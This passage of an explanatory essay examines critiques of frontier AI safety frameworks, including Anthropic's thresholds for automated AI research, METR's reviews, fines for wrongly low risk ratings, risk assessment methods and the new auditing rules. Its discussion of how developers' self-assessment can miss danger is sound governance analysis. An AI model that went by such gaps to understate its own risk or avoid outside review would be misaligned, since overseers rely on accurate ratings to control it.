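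Anthropic's models would meet the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They would also meet it if AI progress sped up dramatically, probably because of automated research.

The second test requires at least twice the normal rate of progress. Anthropic's example is a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Because such gains multiply, two normal years bring

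*9 × 9 = 81*

and progress has doubled if a single year brings roughly an 81-fold improvement. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which may speed up progress by less.

Whether the threshold is met depends heavily on what counts as a normal year of progress. Suppose a year brings a 50-fold improvement. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, that is about 1.8 years of progress, which falls short of the required two. With a sevenfold baseline, two normal years bring a 49-fold improvement, so the threshold is just met. To limit its freedom to pick a convenient baseline, Anthropic requires a doubling of both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen, in each case without significant help from AI. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models. But as AI does more of the research, the progress made without much AI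 help becomes older, and someone has to estimate what current progress would have been without AI.

Anthropic must then judge the cause. A year of 81-fold improvement could come from 27 times as much computing power and the usual threefold gain in efficiency, in which case the company may just have bought more chips. Or it could come from the usual threefold growth in computing power and a 27-fold gain in efficiency, which would suggest automated research but could also reflect a larger staff. Under the policy, Anthropic need only decide whether it is "plausible" that automation substantially explains the doubling, and whether the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. This low standard of proof errs on the side of caution, as Kasirzadeh recommends, but two careful assessors could easily disagree about what is plausible.

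Simpler evidence has become less useful. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish them. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February report, METR warned that researchers' survey answers are hard to calibrate. It also pointed out that research could speed up well before AI fully automates it, so a company that watched only for full automation might notice the speedup too late.

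METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion about the risk from automated research. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to its production software. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace.

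In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Kasirzadeh's paper contained no example of two evaluators placing the same model differently. This comes close to one, although METR said only that a crossing was plausible.

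The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company's pace of development was twice that of the previous year. This isn't enough to establish the doubling described in the policy. The policy's baseline is progress without significant help from AI, which last year's pace may not represent, and the cause of any doubling would still need to be established.

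More evidence might not lead the assessors to agree. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but a third assessor could not repeat the measurement from the public record.

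## What remedies does she propose, and how have others answered?

The sixth problem Kasirzadeh identifies is that developers are not held accountable for false negatives, cases in which they rate a model as less dangerous than it is. She says these errors can arise when developers consider only a narrow set of threats or test each model in isolation. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP set no penalty for either mistake.

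### Paying for a wrong rating

Kasirzadeh suggests that developers take on financial obligations tied to the accuracy of their classifications, which should encourage them to assess their models thoroughly. She also suggests that diverse oversight panels refine the classification criteria over time. She gives each proposal one sentence and doesn't say how large the obligations should be, who would judge accuracy or who would appoint the panels.

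The simplest financial obligation is a fine. A company that cares only about money will put safeguards on a doubtful model if

*p × q × F > C*

where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *q* is the chance that someone later proves the lower rating wrong, *F* is the fine and *C* is the cost of the safeguards. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million, the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and an error has a 25% chance of coming to light. The fine must then exceed $2 billion. If only a catastrophe could prove the rating wrong, *q* is much smaller, and by then the company may be unable to pay. It could pay a deposit or buy insurance in advance, but the insurer would need an estimate of the same risk to set a price.

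A fine for false negatives alone also rewards over-classification. A company that puts every model at the highest level will never have a false negative, but its ratings will carry no information. Fining false alarms as well would partly offset this incentive, but false alarms are even harder to prove, because when nothing goes wrong with a heavily guarded model, either the model was safe or the safeguards worked.

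Companies might also respond by testing or publishing less, because outsiders need evidence to show that a rating is wrong. The fine would work better if outsiders could retest a random sample of models before any harm occurred. Kasirzadeh's panels might do this, but she gives them the job of refining the criteria, not checking individual ratings.

### Three policy paths

Kasirzadeh ends with three paths for policy, which governments and companies could follow at the same time.

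| Path | How it would address the six problems | What she leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the existing frameworks | Experts with varied views of catastrophe would rework the definitions, levels and tests, which she expects to help with all six "to a certain extent" | How to choose the experts, and how they would reach a consensus |
| Add complementary frameworks | Further frameworks would cover groups of models and indirect causes, set more precise thresholds, improve the tests and reduce false negatives | Who would write and run them, and which one prevails if they disagree |
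| Put frameworks inside regulation | Regulators would standardise definitions and thresholds, require broader assessments and give clearer guidance on levels and tests | Which regulator, with what powers and penalties |

Kasirzadeh connects every path with all six problems, so her list gives a policymaker little help in choosing among the paths. They differ more in who has to act. A company can revise its own framework at any time, but it would still be judging its own work. Only regulation can bind an unwilling company, and she warns that rigid rules could soon be out of date.

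### Researchers who cite her

Pistillo (2025), who works at the evaluation group Apollo Research, surveys criticisms in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*. He cites Kasirzadeh for the complaints that companies define capability levels loosely and leave the top of the scale open, and for the suggestion that frameworks should trace causal pathways to catastrophe. He also credits her with proposing precise quantitative risk thresholds so that outsiders can verify a framework. This is only partly right. She asks for "more precise thresholds" when she describes the complementary frameworks, but her main complaint about the figures is that nobody has justified them.

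Kasirzadeh's first proposal is a standard list of precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. If a dangerous task requires skills A, B and C, a model without C can't complete it. Testers could therefore look for these simpler skills and get an earlier warning. If companies used the same list, outsiders could also compare their results.

The method depends on C being necessary. If the task can be completed without C, a model that lacks it may still be dangerous, and the test will produce a false negative. Kasirzadeh's first problem also applies, because one model might supply A and B while another supplies C. Pistillo acknowledges that experts may disagree about the list and that an international standard usually takes about three years. He suggests that companies start with the parts they agree on, through their industry body, the Frontier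 Model Forum.

Pistillo also wants companies to commit to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Ideally, a company would go no further with a model until its safety case succeeded. He reports an estimate that companies have less than a 20% chance of producing safety cases that give high assurance, and he accepts that they may have to adopt this commitment gradually. Anthropic later recommended that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, which resembles his proposal, but the company does not promise to stop if it can't make one.

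*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 work by Kasirzadeh for the claim that the lack of systematic ways to measure AI risk hampers governance. The paper criticises scaling policies for coarse categories, narrow threat models and too little outside oversight. Its alternative adapts a method used in industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors list the features of a system that could cause harm, trace the steps from each feature to its effects on society, and estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is. They record their assumptions and combine the estimates in a report card.

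Take an invented pathway. Each year ten groups try to use a model to make a weapon. One in 100 gets past the safeguards, one in 100 of those makes a working weapon, and one in ten of those uses it. The expected number of attacks per year is

*10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001*

or one in 10,000 years. A reader who thinks the safeguards are weaker than this can change one number and see the effect, which a safety level does not allow. But if each of the three probabilities could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the answer could lie anywhere from one attack in ten years to one in ten million. (The probability of use can't rise above one, so the upper end already assumes that every group with a weapon uses it.) Wisakanto and colleagues ask for broad bands instead of exact probabilities for this reason. Bands make the uncertainty visible, though they don't reduce it.

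### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

Other industries do set limits on risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of British nuclear regulation, which treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The uncertainty in the invented pathway spans both limits, so a regulator with similar rules for AI could not tell whether to permit the model.

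Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) make the practical case for capability thresholds in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*. They argue that a threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to a threat, and let experts agree on whether a model has crossed it. People should debate where to set the threshold when they design the test, before a release depends on the results. One of their examples is whether a model can write malicious code and move through a network without standard security software detecting it. Experts can test that without estimating how many people will attempt such an attack.

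Gekker and colleagues side with Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who argued in 2024 that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds but base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds. That argument came out before Kasirzadeh's paper, so it was not a reply to her, and she thanks Koessler and Anderljung for their feedback.

In Kasirzadeh's terms, a capability threshold gains reliability but loses some validity. Two evaluators are more likely to agree on whether a model can carry out a task than on the chance of a catastrophe, but the model's result on the task may be a poor guide to that chance. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds often leave out circumstances outside the model, such as who wants to attack and what defences exist. The same ability can become more dangerous when a new group of attackers appears, even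 if the test result stays the same.

Ziosi and colleagues list how to tie acceptable risk to actual harm as an open question. The compromise proposed by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung looks sensible, but it only moves the difficult estimate to an earlier stage. Someone still has to explain why a model that passes a given test poses more risk than society should accept. Kasirzadeh says this link between indicator and construct is missing.

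### Why Anthropic dropped its fixed commitments

Anthropic explained the changes in version 3.0 of its RSP without mentioning Kasirzadeh, but its reasons are relevant to her proposals. It describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. The cautious developer could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

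Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, helped devise scaling policies in 2023. He wanted them to push companies to improve their safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause by one company was never a central aim. He thinks the old policy made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, but that nobody knows enough to write rigid commitments that will still make sense years later.

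He also argues that the change lets Anthropic report risk more honestly, because bad news no longer carries an automatic penalty. Under the old policy, a high rating could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to give one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe this as a perverse incentive that could give a misleading picture of the risk.

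This doesn't defeat Kasirzadeh's proposal, because the old policy attached a cost to a high rating, while she wants to attach one to a wrong rating. In the inequality above, the cost of a high rating is *C* and the expected cost of a wrong one is *p × q × F*. Version 1.0 had a large *C* and no *F*, so the only financial incentive was to rate models as safe. Anthropic responded by reducing *C*, whereas Kasirzadeh would add *F*, which leaves the reason for strong safeguards in place.

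Williams and Freund, who don't mention Kasirzadeh either, first reacted badly to the new version but then became more positive. They think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it would not honour. They welcome the risk reports, especially because they cover some models the company uses only internally. But they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more open, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. They also think that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

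Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that dropping a commitment openly is better than breaking it quietly. But he concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", and expects companies to use their competitors as an excuse for almost any risk. His claim that there are no commitments is too strong if he means the policy's text, since Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing protections and publishing a risk report every three to six months. It is fair as a judgment of how far people can rely on such commitments, because Anthropic can revise these too.

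Pointing to competitors can be dangerous when companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. Suppose each new model raises the yearly risk by 10% over the models already on the market, and every company considers 10% acceptable. After ten releases, the yearly risk is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) its original level. Ziosi and colleagues warn that comparisons with a shifting baseline can hide such an increase. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to report absolute risk as well. If an argument based on marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board, must also approve the risk report.

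### What the new rules check

Governments have partly adopted the kind of regulation Kasirzadeh proposes, but a rule can require a company to assess its models without ensuring that anyone checks whether the assessment is right.

California's SB 53 mostly regulates procedure. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and regularly report on catastrophic risk. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a company would not be fined for an honest mistake in a reasonable assessment. Even if the full fine applied to every false negative, the company in the earlier example would face an expected fine of $50,000 for leaving out safeguards that cost $100 million.

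The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to checking accuracy. According to Ziosi and colleagues, signatories must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin for errors, including tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. They must also monitor models after release and, under specified conditions, bring in independent assessors, who can find that a rating is wrong. But the code lets companies express risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which are as ambiguous as Anthropic's verbal ratings.

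Under Anthropic's policy, procedure and accuracy are checked separately. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedural commitments. By design, this review does not cover "substantive outcomes". External reviewers examine the substance of a risk report. They read a nearly complete version, judge its reasoning, say where they disagree and publish their findings. They are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic.

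This substantive review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. So if Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model falls short of the threshold, it has no duty to let outsiders check that conclusion. The Trust can still ask for a review, and Anthropic has invited METR to carry out reviews before they were required. But this is a weak arrangement for catching false negatives, and a fixed schedule of reviews would be better.

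In December 2026, the White House and the leading AI companies agreed on dates for a set of voluntary commitments. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding and says companies must hire external safety auditors by the end of the month to meet its first deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The hiring deadline is procedural, and auditors can check the accuracy of a company's ratings only if they can re-examine the evidence behind them.

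Auditors will also need some independence from the companies that hire them. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on earlier audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block bad results. Proposed remedies include pooling the funding, having a regulator assign auditors in rotation, and giving auditors a legal right to publish critical findings.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged the limits of self-reporting, saying of the company's risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower development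 at the frontier.

A duty to assess risk only requires a company to follow a procedure unless someone checks the result. Testing, auditing and embedded evaluators could provide that check. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They may see evidence that the company would have left out of a report, which makes them better placed than most auditors to find a false negative. The speed limit and the slower pace would depend on accurate ratings without checking them, because someone would have to decide when a model had become capable enough for the limits to apply.
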